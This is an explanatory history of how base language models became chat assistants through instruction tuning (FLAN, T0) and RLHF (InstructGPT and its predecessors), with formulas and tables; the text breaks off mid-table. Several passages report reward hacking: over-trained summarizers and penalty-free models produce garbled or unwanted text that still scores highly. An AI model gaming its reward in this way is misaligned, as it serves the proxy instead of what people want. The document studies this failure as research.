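# How language models became chat assistants: instruction tuning and preference-based fine-tuning in 2021–2022

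## What turns a base model into a chat assistant?

A chat assistant is a language model trained to answer a user's requests in conversation. The best-known early example is ChatGPT, which the American company OpenAI released in November 2022. Every chat assistant starts as a base model, which has learned only to predict how text continues, and becomes an assistant through a second, much smaller round of training. Between September 2021 and September 2022, five organisations published methods for this second round: Google, the research collaboration BigScience, OpenAI, Anthropic (a company founded by former OpenAI staff) and DeepMind (a London laboratory with the same parent company as Google). Their methods and dates overlap a good deal, which raises the question of whether chat assistants would still have arrived, and how much later, if one of the five had done nothing in those twelve months.

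### What a base model does with a request

Developers make a base model by pretraining. They collect a very large body of text, mostly from the web, and cut it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Then they adjust the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until it gives a high probability to whichever token comes next. A user can then type some text, called the prompt, and the model extends it token by token. This procedure treats a request like any other text, rather than as something that calls for an answer.

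*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) shows outputs from OpenAI's base model GPT-3 beside those from InstructGPT, a version trained to follow instructions. One prompt is a request, in French, for a short story about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece. GPT-3 responds with three more writing assignments, including one for a story about a child whose imaginary friend lets him travel through time. InstructGPT writes the requested story, in which the frog travels to Greece in a time machine.

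Other prompts in the same paper go wrong in the same way. After a definition of "serendipity" and the instruction to use the word in a sentence, GPT-3 produced three further definitions, each with the same instruction behind it. After a recipe for stuffed zucchini and a request for a shopping list, it supplied the missing last step of the recipe, the baking. (InstructGPT also wrote a line about baking first, and then the list.)

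These are reasonable continuations. A page of writing exercises usually holds more than one, and the step after sprinkling cheese in a recipe is usually baking. GPT-3 does answer when the prompt's layout makes an answer the likely continuation. Given a news report followed by three numbered questions, it wrote three numbered answers, the first of them wrong. Ouyang and colleagues picked the French prompt to show the contrast, and the zucchini and serendipity prompts are among five they picked from fifteen, though they did not pick among the outputs. The examples therefore show what the failure looks like but not how common it was. For one question about computer code, where the printed GPT-3 output is a list of multiple-choice options, they report that GPT-3 answers properly about half the time.

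### How GPT-3 made the gap visible

Before GPT-3, few people had reason to give a language model instructions. They usually adapted a pretrained model to a task by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of data. A team that wanted to classify film reviews as positive or negative, for example, collected thousands of labelled reviews and fine-tuned a model on them. The resulting model was built for that one task, so the next task needed a new dataset.

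Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, tried to do without fine-tuning the model for each task. They trained GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters, ten times as many as any earlier model of its kind, and then specified each task only in the prompt. In few-shot use, the prompt contains worked examples, typically between 10 and 100. One-shot use allows a single example, and zero-shot use allows only a description of the task. The model's parameters stay the same in all three settings, so any change in its behaviour comes from the prompt.

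GPT-3 could do many tasks, but its performance depended on how it was prompted. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, it scored 64.3 per cent with no examples in the prompt (zero-shot), 68.0 per cent with one and 71.2 per cent with several (few-shot). The few-shot score was a record among systems that answer without looking anything up. On many tasks, the gap between zero-shot and few-shot results grew with the size of the model. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021), Wei, Bosma and colleagues noted that GPT-3 did much worse without examples on reading comprehension and some other tasks. They suggested that a bare instruction resembles the text of pretraining less than a list of worked examples does.

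There was a gap between what GPT-3 could do and what users could easily get it to do. People normally just say what they want done, without giving examples. This is zero-shot use, and it showed the least of GPT-3's ability. Someone skilled at writing prompts could get far more out of the same model. Smaller models had less untapped ability, so the problem mattered less with them.

In May 2020, Brown and colleagues wrote in their discussion of limitations that useful systems, "for example virtual assistants", might be better thought of as taking goal-directed actions than as making predictions. They expected pure prediction to run into limits, and they listed learning the objective from humans and fine-tuning with reinforcement learning among the promising next steps. Several laboratories took this direction in 2021 and 2022.

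Only OpenAI built its assistants on GPT-3 itself. Google, DeepMind and Anthropic trained their own large base models, and BigScience started from a smaller one that Google had published. These groups shared GPT-3 as an example, and Google and BigScience also compared their instruction-following models' results with GPT-3's.

### Prompts, imitation and human judgement

The easiest remedy is a better prompt. Two members of the InstructGPT team each spent an hour competing to find the best text to put before a user's request so that GPT-3 would carry it out. Askell, Bai and colleagues went further in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), Anthropic's first paper on assistants. Two of them wrote 14 fictional conversations between a person and a helpful AI, 4,600 words in all, and placed these before the real conversation. After so many helpful replies, the most likely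 continuation is another helpful reply. None of the fictional conversations showed the AI refusing a dangerous request, but the models still often avoided harmful behaviour.

Askell and colleagues also doubted that prompting would be enough. A prompted model may imitate a blend of what its training text contains. If an honest-sounding character in that text implies that it can book a flight, for instance, the model would imply the same, even if it can't. Other projects still used prompting as a starting point. Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022), in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, started DeepMind's assistant Sparrow as a base model prompted with a hand-written sample dialogue, and collected their first human judgements on that version.

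Imitation changes the model itself. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers train a model on pairs of a request and a good response, with the same next-token method as in pretraining, until it tends to produce responses of that kind. Where the examples come from makes a large difference. Instruction tuning is supervised fine-tuning on many different tasks, each phrased as an instruction, in the hope that the model will then follow instructions for tasks it has never met. Its early practitioners took the tasks from datasets that researchers had already built for other purposes:

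- Mishra, Khashabi and colleagues (2021), in *Cross-Task Generalization via Natural Language Crowdsourcing Instructions*, reused the directions that dataset builders had once written for paid online workers, and so assembled Natural Instructions, a collection of 61 tasks.
- Wei and colleagues at Google wrote ten instruction templates for each of 62 datasets and called the resulting model FLAN.
- For BigScience's model T0, Webson, Raffel and colleagues (2021), in *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, put out an open call for such templates, which 36 people answered.

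OpenAI instead paid contractors to write good responses, many of them to requests from its own customers. Writing and brainstorming made up about 57 per cent of the requests that Ouyang and colleagues collected, while classification and question answering, the main tasks in academic datasets, made up about 18 per cent. A model can therefore be good at following academic instructions and still be poorly suited to what customers want.

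Training on human judgements is easier for the people involved because they only have to recognise a good response rather than write one. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) expected the method to help most where people have intuitions that are easy to elicit but hard to write down as rules. The method also provides examples of what to avoid, which imitation does not.

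The usual form of preference-based fine-tuning is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The model writes two or more responses to the same request, and a person marks which is better. Records of these choices are called preference data. Developers train a second model, the reward model (Anthropic calls it a preference model), to predict the choices by giving each response a score. The first model then writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the first model to make high-scoring responses more likely. Most early work on language models used proximal policy optimization (PPO) as the algorithm. Because the reward model only approximates human judgement, too much training against it can lead the first model to write poor responses that still score well. Developers therefore usually add a KL penalty, which reduces the reward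 as the model's output probabilities move away from those it started with.

Human judgements can improve a model's answers without reinforcement learning. For the dialogue system LaMDA, Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022, *LaMDA*) had workers rate single replies, for example as sensible or unsafe, and used the ratings to filter and rank the model's candidate replies. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021, *WebGPT*) got their best results with WebGPT, OpenAI's question-answering system with a web browser, by generating several answers and keeping the one that the reward model scored highest. Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022, *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*) did use reinforcement learning for DeepMind's GopherCite, which backs its answers with quotations. They first fine-tuned it on its own answers that raters had approved and then applied RLHF.

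When OpenAI's contractors compared outputs, they ranked the model trained with RLHF highest, followed by the model trained on demonstrations, GPT-3 with a good prompt, and plain GPT-3. Both kinds of fine-tuning took little computing compared with pretraining. Ouyang and colleagues report that pretraining GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days (one is a day's work for a machine that does a million billion operations per second), while supervised fine-tuning of the largest model took 4.9 and the RLHF run took 60. In *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), the announcement of InstructGPT, OpenAI inferred that such training mostly "unlocks" abilities the base model already had.

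If that is right, then by 2021 any organisation with a large base model could afford the computing needed to turn it into an assistant. But the figures don't include what people contributed. OpenAI had about 40 contractors and a stream of real requests from paying customers, and it was hard for a laboratory without a product to get similar requests.

### The main publications in order

The table runs from the first of the instruction-tuning papers to the release of ChatGPT. Sizes are in parameters (M for million, B for billion). If a project trained several models, the table gives the size of the largest.

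| Published | System | Described by | Organisation | Base model | Training signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Natural Instructions | Mishra and colleagues | Allen Institute for AI, University of Washington, Arizona State University | BART-base, 140M | Supervised, on tasks with instructions |
| September 2021 | FLAN | Wei and colleagues | Google | LaMDA before dialogue training, 137B | Supervised, on tasks with instructions |
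| October 2021 | T0 | Webson and colleagues | BigScience | T5, 11B | Supervised, on tasks with instructions |
| December 2021 | Anthropic's first assistant | Askell and colleagues | Anthropic | Own model, 52B | Long prompt; separate tests of preference models |
| December 2021 | WebGPT | Nakano and colleagues | OpenAI | GPT-3 | Imitation, then choice of the best answer by a reward model |
| January 2022 | LaMDA | Thoppilan and colleagues | Google | Own model, 137B | Supervised, with ratings of single replies for filtering and ranking |
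| January 2022 (paper in March) | InstructGPT | Ouyang and colleagues | OpenAI | GPT-3, 175B | Demonstrations, then RLHF |
| March 2022 | GopherCite | Menick and colleagues | DeepMind | Gopher, 280B | Imitation of approved answers, then RLHF |
| April 2022 | Anthropic's RLHF assistant | Bai and colleagues | Anthropic | Own model, 52B | RLHF |
| September 2022 | Sparrow | Glaese and colleagues | DeepMind | Chinchilla, 70B | RLHF, with added judgements of rule-breaking |
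| November 2022 | ChatGPT | No paper | OpenAI | GPT-3.5 series, size unpublished | Demonstrations and RLHF, in dialogue form |

The table gives publication dates, which can be as much as a year later than the work itself. OpenAI announced InstructGPT on 27 January 2022, but had deployed an earlier version in January 2021, three months before the first row of the table. That version was trained only on demonstrations. The Natural Instructions paper suggests that such models were in use, because its GPT-3 comparison ran on an OpenAI engine named "davinci-instruct", but the paper was later revised, so this does not establish when the comparison took place. Google also published out of order. FLAN, from September 2021, is a fine-tuned version of a base model whose own paper followed in January 2022. The order of the rows is therefore not necessarily the order in which people had the ideas, and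 a later project did not necessarily learn from an earlier one.

### Three separate claims of inevitability

"Chat assistants were bound to come" can mean that someone would fine-tune language models to follow instructions, that someone would train them on human preferences, or that someone would release a chatbot to the general public. Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the others. FLAN and T0 follow instructions, but they used no preference data and are not conversational systems. InstructGPT had both instruction following and preference training, but users reached it through an interface for programmers, which had a waiting list for most of the project, and only 8.4 per cent of the requests in its data counted as chat. A public release requires a company willing to pay for it and risk embarrassment over what the model may say, and parallel research papers do not show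 that a second company was about to do it.

An outcome is overdetermined when any one of several causes would have produced it at nearly the same time. Counterfactual delay is how much later something would have happened without a particular project or person. T0 appeared one month after FLAN, so if Google had never published FLAN, a large published demonstration of instruction tuning might have been delayed by about a month. That estimate assumes BigScience would have done the same work without Google's paper.

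It also keeps everything before 2021 in place. If two projects both draw on the same earlier paper, model or team, losing one of them makes little difference, but losing the earlier work sets both back. Instruction tuning might have needed only one of FLAN and T0, and still might have come much later without GPT-3.

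## What did learning from human preferences look like before 2021?

The preference-based method used to train InstructGPT was several years old when OpenAI announced the model in January 2022. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind had tried it on simulated robots and Atari games in 2017. OpenAI applied it to language models in 2019, and a year later used it to train models to summarize Reddit posts. People preferred the models' summaries to the human-written ones. OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind could all build on this work when they trained assistants in 2022.

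### Robots and Atari games

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts and receives a number, called the reward, and training makes highly rewarded behaviour more frequent. In a video game the score can serve as the reward, but most useful tasks have no score. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gave the example of a robot that scrambles an egg. A programmer would have to define success in terms of the robot's sensors, and a rough definition often leads to behaviour that meets the definition but isn't what anyone wanted.

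Six researchers, three at OpenAI and three at DeepMind, asked people to watch the agent instead. A person saw two clips of its behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one. The researchers trained a reward model on these choices and used its scores to train the agent. As training continued, people compared clips of the agent's newer behaviour. The reward model made this practical because an agent may need thousands of hours of experience, but people had to judge less than 1 per cent of it.

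On eight simulated robotics tasks, agents trained on 700 human comparisons per task performed nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward. Results were mixed on seven Atari games, which used 5,500 comparisons each. The agents improved on most games and matched or beat ordinary reinforcement learning on some, but with human feedback they never got past the first level of Q*bert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing to judge. In the best-known result, a simulated hopping robot learned to do a backflip, land upright and repeat it, a task for which no reward function existed. The training used 900 comparisons, made in under an hour.

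When the researchers collected all their comparisons at the start of training, the results were much worse. In Pong, one such agent learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, so it repeated the same volley endlessly. The reward model had been trained only on early, clumsy play, which made its scores a poor guide to the agent's later play, and the same problem would arise with language models.

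The basic idea predated the paper by Christiano and colleagues. They wrote that their algorithm followed the same approach as 2012 and 2014 work by Akrour and others, and that their way of asking for comparisons closely followed a 2012 paper by Wilson and others. Knox and Stone's TAMER system had also learned a reward from human feedback, in simpler settings. The earlier experiments by Akrour's group involved at most four degrees of freedom (independent ways of moving) and rewards built from features a programmer had chosen by hand. Wilson's group used simulated feedback. Christiano and colleagues presented scale as their main contribution. They used deep neural networks, bodies with dozens of degrees of freedom, and games with no hand-made features.

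### From choices to scores

A reward model has to give each response a number, but people supply only choices. A formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 connects the two. If two responses have the scores r₁ and r₂, the formula gives the probability that a person prefers the first:

P(first preferred) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂))

Dividing the top and bottom by exp(r₁) turns this into 1 / (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂))), which is σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ is the logistic function. The probability therefore depends only on the difference between the scores. Adding 100 to every score would not change it, so developers fix the zero point by convention. Similarly, the difference between two chess players' ratings predicts how often one will beat the other.

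Training looks for the scores that make people's actual choices as probable as possible. Call the score of the preferred response r_w (for winner) and that of the other r_l (for loser). The reward model gave the observed choice a probability of σ(r_w − r_l). Multiplying these probabilities over all comparisons gives the probability of the whole dataset. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and a minus sign turns the search for a maximum into a search for a minimum. Each comparison then contributes this loss:

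loss = −log σ(r_w − r_l)

Suppose the winner's score is 1 point higher than the loser's. Since exp(−1) is about 0.368, the predicted probability is 1 / 1.368, or 73 per cent. The loss is −log 0.731, about 0.31 (with natural logarithms). Other gaps give these values:

| Winner's score minus loser's | Predicted chance of the observed choice | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 27% | 1.31 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 |
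| 1 | 73% | 0.31 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 |

Comparisons in which the reward model ranks the two responses in the wrong order produce the largest loss and change its parameters most. The slope of the loss has magnitude 0.73 at a gap of −1 and 0.27 at a gap of 1. Disagreement between people keeps the gaps from growing without limit. If 73 people in 100 prefer one response and 27 prefer the other, the average loss is lowest when the gap is about 1.

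The formula also implies that people almost never err when one option is far better. Christiano and colleagues thought this unrealistic, so they assumed a 10 per cent chance that a person answers at random. For the robots and games, a clip's score was the sum of the predicted rewards at each moment. For a language model, the reward model usually gives one score to the whole response.

### GPT-2 and the summaries that copied

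*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, OpenAI's predecessor to GPT-3. In the two simplest tasks, which concerned style, the model had to continue a short passage from a book, cheerfully in one task and with vivid physical description in the other. Workers hired through Scale AI saw four continuations and picked the best. (With four options, the formula has four terms in the denominator instead of two.) Training on about 5,000 such choices was enough for labelers to prefer the trained model's continuations to the original model's 88 per cent of the time for cheerfulness and 86 per cent for description.

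Summarization was harder. The team collected 60,000 choices for each of two datasets, one of news articles and one of Reddit posts that included the poster's own short summary. Labelers preferred summaries made by simply copying the text's first three sentences to the trained model's, by 55 to 45 per cent on Reddit and 60 to 40 on news. They also preferred the model's summaries to the human-written ones for 96 per cent of the Reddit posts and 84 per cent of the articles, figures that Ziegler and colleagues found worrying.

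The trained model was mostly copying too. It copied whole sentences from the source 71 per cent of the time on Reddit posts and 98 per cent on news, though it did skip greetings and other preamble. The instructions told labelers to mark down statements that were not in the text, but did not mention copying. Copied sentences are also quicker to check than paraphrases, which have to be read against the original, so labelers who want to work fast will tend to favour copies. The reward model then learns to score copies highly, and reinforcement learning produces more of them.

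Copying helped keep summaries accurate. When Ziegler and colleagues checked 30 summaries from each dataset, 26 of the preference-trained model's Reddit summaries and 29 of its news summaries were accurate, compared with 8 and 19 for a model trained only to imitate human summaries. But the researchers had not set out to get accuracy by copying. When choosing among four options, they agreed with the labelers only about 40 per cent of the time, compared with about 60 per cent among themselves and 25 per cent by chance. They blamed much of the problem on collecting labels continuously while the model trained. By the time they identified a careless worker, some of that worker's choices could already have been used to train the reward model.

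### Better labels, better summaries

For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues changed how the team worked with its labelers. They collected comparisons in large batches between training runs, which gave them time to check the data. They wrote detailed instructions, answered labelers' questions in a shared chat room and gave regular feedback. Labelers now agreed with researchers on 77 per cent of a sample of comparisons, about as often as researchers agreed with each other (73 per cent). The task was to summarise Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens, and the released dataset has 64,832 comparisons between pairs of summaries.

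The models had the same design as GPT-3, with 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters. Each first learned to imitate human summaries and was then trained against a reward model. Labelers preferred the smaller model's summaries to human-written ones 61 per cent of the time, compared with 43 per cent for a model ten times as large trained only by imitation. Part of the improvement came from the preference-trained models writing longer summaries. After a correction for length, labelers still preferred the 6.7-billion-parameter model's summaries to the human-written ones about 65 per cent of the time. The models also wrote good summaries of news articles, which they had not been trained to summarise.

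This was the first strong evidence from the OpenAI line of work that preference training could do more for a language model than a large increase in size. But some of the advantage may have come from the extra care and money that went into the feedback. The comparisons took thousands of hours of paid work, and Stiennon and colleagues could not put the same effort into collecting high-quality demonstrations. Their imitation models learned instead from ordinary summaries written by Reddit users.

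Reinforcement learning for the 6.7-billion-parameter model took about 320 GPU-days, equivalent to running one graphics processor for 320 days. Stiennon and colleagues wrote that the same method could apply to any task in which people can compare samples, and they listed dialogue first. InstructGPT kept most of the method and applied it to a wider range of tasks.

### What the KL penalty prevents

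For the second stage of RLHF, write π(y|x) for the probability that the model in training gives to a response y to the prompt x, and ρ(y|x) for the probability that its starting version gives to the same response. The reward is then:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / ρ(y|x) )

The first term is the reward model's score. The second is the KL penalty, and β sets its strength. If training has made a summary 20 times as likely as it was at the start, the logarithm is about 3. Ziegler and colleagues used a β of 0.1 for news, so the penalty would lower such a summary's score by 0.3 points, on a scale where the scores of the original model's outputs had a standard deviation of 1. The average of the logarithm over the model's responses is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

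PPO maximises the score. After each batch of scored responses, it raises the probability of tokens that led to better scores than expected and lowers the probability of those that led to worse ones. A separate network, the value function, estimates the expected score. PPO also limits how much a single update can change the probabilities, while the KL penalty discourages drift over the whole run.

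For a given prompt, perfect training on this reward would find the probabilities π that add up to 1 and make the average of r − β log(π/ρ) as large as possible. At that maximum, shifting a little probability from one response to another cannot raise the average, so r − β log(π/ρ) must be the same for every response. It follows that π(y|x) is proportional to ρ(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β).

If two responses are equally likely under the starting model and their scores differ by 1 point, the ideal trained model with β set to 1 writes the higher-scoring one 73 per cent of the times it writes either. With β set to 0.1, it writes that response about 22,000 times as often as the other. With no penalty, it would write only the highest-scoring response, however strange. Korbak (2024), in *Aligning language models with human preferences*, interprets the formula as Bayesian inference. The starting model is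 the prior, the belief held before seeing the evidence, and the scores are the evidence about what people want. On this reading, training ideally reweights the responses the starting model could already write. Real runs fall short of this ideal, and Ziegler and colleagues measured a sizeable gap after two million training responses.

They also tried training with no penalty. The reward came from a classifier that identified positive product reviews, and the task was to continue a passage about a woman's love for a man. One continuation included "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" The classifier had been trained on real reviews, so its scores for text like this were meaningless.

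A penalty that is too weak causes a similar failure, as Stiennon and colleagues showed by training a series of models with different values of β against an early version of their reward model. As the models moved away from their starting point, labelers liked the summaries more at first and then less, while the predicted scores kept rising. Eventually, higher scores went with worse summaries. For a post complaining about a landlord who would not repair a fridge, the over-trained model's summary began "landlord stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair despite tried reasonable compromise offer???" Most of its other printed summaries used the same odd phrases, though the summaries still conveyed the rough gist of the posts.

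The KL penalty keeps text fluent whatever the reward is, but it can't make up for a wrong reward, as Ziegler's team discovered by accident. A bug reversed the signs of both the reward and the penalty. The instructions told labelers to rate sexually explicit text very low, so the model learned, while the researchers slept, to produce only sexually explicit text, still in natural language.

OpenAI took the penalty from work at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019) used it to train chatbots in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, two months before Ziegler's paper appeared, and both OpenAI papers cite that work for the penalty. The reward combined signals such as positive sentiment in the user's replies, the length of the conversation and the number of times the user typed "ha". The chatbots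 learned from 14,232 existing exchanges between people and more than 40 earlier bots.

Without the penalty, Jaques and colleagues' bot asked a question at every turn and filled each message to the maximum length with near-nonsense. With it, the bots became polite and cheerful. Users rated each bot on five seven-point scales, and the totals were low even with the penalty, at 14.0 to 14.7 out of 35, compared with 10.6 to 11.9 without it. Jaques and colleagues also reported that the trained bots got warmer reactions than the bot they started from, but no better ratings for quality. Users could also vote on single messages, but they voted too rarely for the votes to be of much use. The researchers concluded that reading people's reactions would scale better than asking for judgements. OpenAI avoided the shortage of votes by paying people to make comparisons.

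### How close were other groups?

*Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* (Böhm, Gao and colleagues, 2019), from universities in Germany and Israel, presented a very similar idea in the same month as Ziegler's paper. Most earlier work on training summarisers with reinforcement learning had used ROUGE as the reward, which counts the word sequences a summary shares with a human-written one. Böhm and colleagues compared ROUGE with crowd workers' ratings of 2,500 summaries of news articles. More than half of the summaries with good ROUGE scores were not good by the human ratings.

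Böhm and colleagues then trained a reward model on those ratings. They trained one version to predict the ratings and another to predict which of two summaries was rated higher, using the same formula as Christiano and colleagues. The second version generally worked better. Summarisers trained with the learned reward got higher human ratings than the best existing systems. They worked on a much smaller scale than OpenAI, with ratings that other researchers had collected. They also left BERT, the pretrained language model inside their best reward model, unchanged, partly because they had so little data.

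Researchers in machine translation had started earlier. According to Ziegler and colleagues, Nguyen and others (2017) trained a translation system on an automatic score that they had distorted to resemble human ratings, while Kreutzer and others (2018) used real human evaluations. Stiennon and colleagues trace their reward model to work outside reinforcement learning, on ranking search results, where engineers had long learned from users' clicks which of two pages was the better answer.

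In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) at DeepMind proposed the 2017 paper's method as a general way to make AI systems do what their users intend. A reward model would learn what users want, and reinforcement learning would train the system to achieve it. The plan assumed that a model can learn people's intentions accurately enough, and that for many tasks it is easier to judge a result than to produce it. For tasks too complex for a person to judge, Leike and colleagues suggested using AI systems trained on simpler tasks to help with the judging, an approach they called recursive reward modeling.

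In the same month, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, added demonstrations to the method. Their agents first imitated an expert player and then improved using a reward model, the same order later used to train InstructGPT.

By late 2019, every part of the method existed somewhere outside OpenAI. Academic groups had learned rewards from comparisons of text, trained language systems on human judgements and kept them fluent with a KL penalty. They lacked a large general-purpose language model together with tens of thousands of new comparisons, and the money for both. If OpenAI had dropped the subject in 2018, the idea would probably have survived, but a demonstration as convincing as the 2020 summaries might have taken longer. DeepMind could have produced one, having co-written the 2017 paper and published its own plan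 a year later. But GopherCite, its question-answering system trained with RLHF, did not appear until March 2022, so knowing the method was evidently not enough to make a laboratory apply it to language quickly.

### Why OpenAI worked on it

Paul Christiano, the first author of the 2017 paper, described his reasons in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He believed that the simplest plausible way to make AI systems safe was to have people evaluate the systems' actions and to train on those evaluations. He also expected simple versions to fail eventually, because people can't reliably judge the actions of systems that know more than they do. The techniques that interested him were meant to fix this. In iterated amplification, a person answers hard questions with help from AI assistants, and those answers are used to train a better assistant. In debate, which his colleague Geoffrey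 Irving favoured, two AI systems argue for different answers in front of a human judge.

Both techniques need a model that can learn from expensive human judgements. According to Christiano, most machine learning researchers he spoke to before 2017 thought such training was impractical, so they were not interested in the problems that would come later. He worked on RLHF to show that this first step was possible. He considered starting with simulated feedback, but his manager, Dario Amodei, persuaded him that feedback from real people would be more convincing.

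He wrote this in January 2023, shortly after ChatGPT's release, replying to critics who thought RLHF had made AI more profitable and so more dangerous. That gave him a reason to stress safety, but the older papers support him. In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues gave amplification, debate and recursive reward modeling as reasons for working on language, since people explain complex ideas to each other in words. In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues wrote that they were motivated partly by longer-term worries about misaligned AI, and that they hoped to train AI systems to help people with evaluation. The 2017 paper also cites such worries, though its main argument is the practical one about goals that are hard to specify.

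Recent histories mostly give the practical reason. RLHF Book's *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, a lecture accompanying Nathan Lambert's textbook, lists four reasons for developing RLHF. The first is that many goals are easy to judge but hard to write down as a reward, which matches the opening argument of the 2017 paper. Another, that pretraining does not optimise for "assistant behavior", fits the work of 2022 better than the experiments with robots. Amplification and debate are not on the list. The textbook's history chapter, Manning's *A Tiny History of RLHF*, does note that some of the founding work was for uses quite unlike modern language models. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, also looks for the method's roots well beyond OpenAI, in economics, philosophy and optimal control.

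Kreutzer's translation work and Jaques's chatbots applied reinforcement learning to human reactions to text before Ziegler's paper, which the lecture calls the first RLHF on language models. The lecture is right if the claim is limited to large pretrained models trained on people's explicit choices. Ziegler's paper also brought PPO into this line of work. Christiano and colleagues had used two older algorithms in their 2017 paper, A2C for the games and TRPO for the robots, although *Improved Algorithms for Differentially Private Language Model Alignment* (2025) credits that paper with combining human feedback and PPO. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still teaches Bradley–Terry reward models and PPO with a KL penalty, alongside newer methods that learn from preferences more directly.

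Christiano is the only source for one part of his account. He says that in mid-2017 he built a prototype that applied the method to language models, with help from his colleague Alec Radford. It used LSTMs, an older kind of neural network that was soon replaced by the transformer, the design behind GPT-2 and GPT-3, and it did not look promising enough to scale up. Christiano had hoped to finish a version with language models in the first half of 2018, but Ziegler's paper came out in September 2019, after Irving had put together a larger team and built the software for it. In the meantime, OpenAI had trained GPT-2. If the prototype failed because its language model was too weak, then starting preference training earlier would have helped little, and the date of the first useful results depended on progress in pretraining.

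## How did FLAN and T0 reach the same method within weeks?

Google published FLAN in September 2021, and BigScience published T0 in October. Each team gathered 62 existing datasets, sorted them into twelve types of task and rewrote the examples as instructions. Each then fine-tuned a model on some types of task and tested it on others. The matching numbers look like a coincidence, since the two lists of datasets differ.

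The teams started from different questions. The Google team behind FLAN wanted large models to be useful to people who don't know how to write prompts that resemble pretraining text. The BigScience team behind T0 wanted to test the theory that GPT-3 got its abilities by accidentally learning tasks from web pages. For example, a page of trivia questions with answers is also training data for question answering. If the theory is right, deliberately training a much smaller model on many tasks should give it similar abilities.

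Both teams could rely mostly on existing work. The datasets were available in public dataset libraries, GPT-3 had already shown that a model could perform a task specified in its prompt, and three other groups had published smaller experiments of the same kind in April 2021.

### From a labelled dataset to instructions

One of the datasets, RTE, tests natural language inference, which means deciding whether one sentence follows from another. An entry in RTE has three parts:

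- a premise: "No Weapons of Mass Destruction Found in Iraq Yet."
- a hypothesis: "Weapons of Mass Destruction Found in Iraq."
- a label: 1, which stands for "does not follow"

A conventional classifier learns to output the 1. For instruction tuning, people write templates with gaps for the premise and hypothesis, and a program fills the gaps for every entry. BigScience's collection has ten templates for RTE. Three of them give these results:

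| Prompt | Correct answer |
|---|---|
| Suppose No Weapons of Mass Destruction Found in Iraq Yet. Can we infer that "Weapons of Mass Destruction Found in Iraq."? Yes or no? | No |
| No Weapons of Mass Destruction Found in Iraq Yet. Question: Weapons of Mass Destruction Found in Iraq. True or False? | False |
| No Weapons of Mass Destruction Found in Iraq Yet. Are we justified in saying that "Weapons of Mass Destruction Found in Iraq."? Yes or no? | No |

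The wording is clumsy in places because the program pastes the text in unchanged. The model then learns to produce the answer token by token, as in any supervised fine-tuning. Both teams also included templates that reverse a task. For example, they can use a dataset of film reviews with ratings to ask the model to write a review as well as to judge one.

Google's earlier model T5 was also trained on several tasks at once, but its prompts mostly marked each task with a tag, such as "cb" for one inference dataset. Unlike a tag, an instruction such as "Does the premise entail the hypothesis?" can describe a task that wasn't in the training data, but this only helps if the model has learned to follow instructions. Google's untuned base model hadn't learned to do so, and when Wei and colleagues asked it to translate "The dog runs" into French, it continued with "The dog runs after the cat".

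Testing whether a model has learned to follow instructions in general requires tasks that differ from the training tasks. Both teams therefore held out whole types of task. To test inference, they trained on no inference datasets. But they disagreed about what counts as a different type. Google also dropped paraphrase datasets before testing inference, because two sentences that mean the same thing follow from each other. BigScience kept them, reasoning that inference only has to hold in one direction. One of its researchers looked through two inference datasets and found almost no entailed sentences that were also paraphrases.

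Google trained a separate version of FLAN for each task type it tested. BigScience trained one main model and permanently held out four types of task: inference, sentence completion, working out what a pronoun refers to, and working out which sense of a word a sentence uses. BigScience therefore used the ten RTE templates only to test T0.

### What FLAN could and could not do

FLAN's base model, LaMDA-PT, had 137 billion parameters and was pretrained on 2.49 trillion tokens of web pages, dialogue and Wikipedia. Wei and colleagues used at most 30,000 examples from any one dataset, so that large datasets would not dominate. For classification tasks, they listed the permitted answers at the end of the prompt. Without the list, a model may spread its probability over many ways of saying "yes" and so seem to favour "no". The tuning took about 60 hours on 128 cores of Google's AI chips and used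 fewer than 2 per cent as many training steps as the pretraining.

FLAN outscored zero-shot GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets and few-shot GPT-3 on 10. For these counts, Wei and colleagues used whichever template did best on a separate set of labelled examples. The table gives zero-shot scores for five of the tests, with FLAN's averaged over its templates. The translation scores are in BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations, and the others are percentages of correct answers.

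| Test | Untuned base model | GPT-3 | FLAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTE (inference) | 73.3 | 63.5 | 78.3 |
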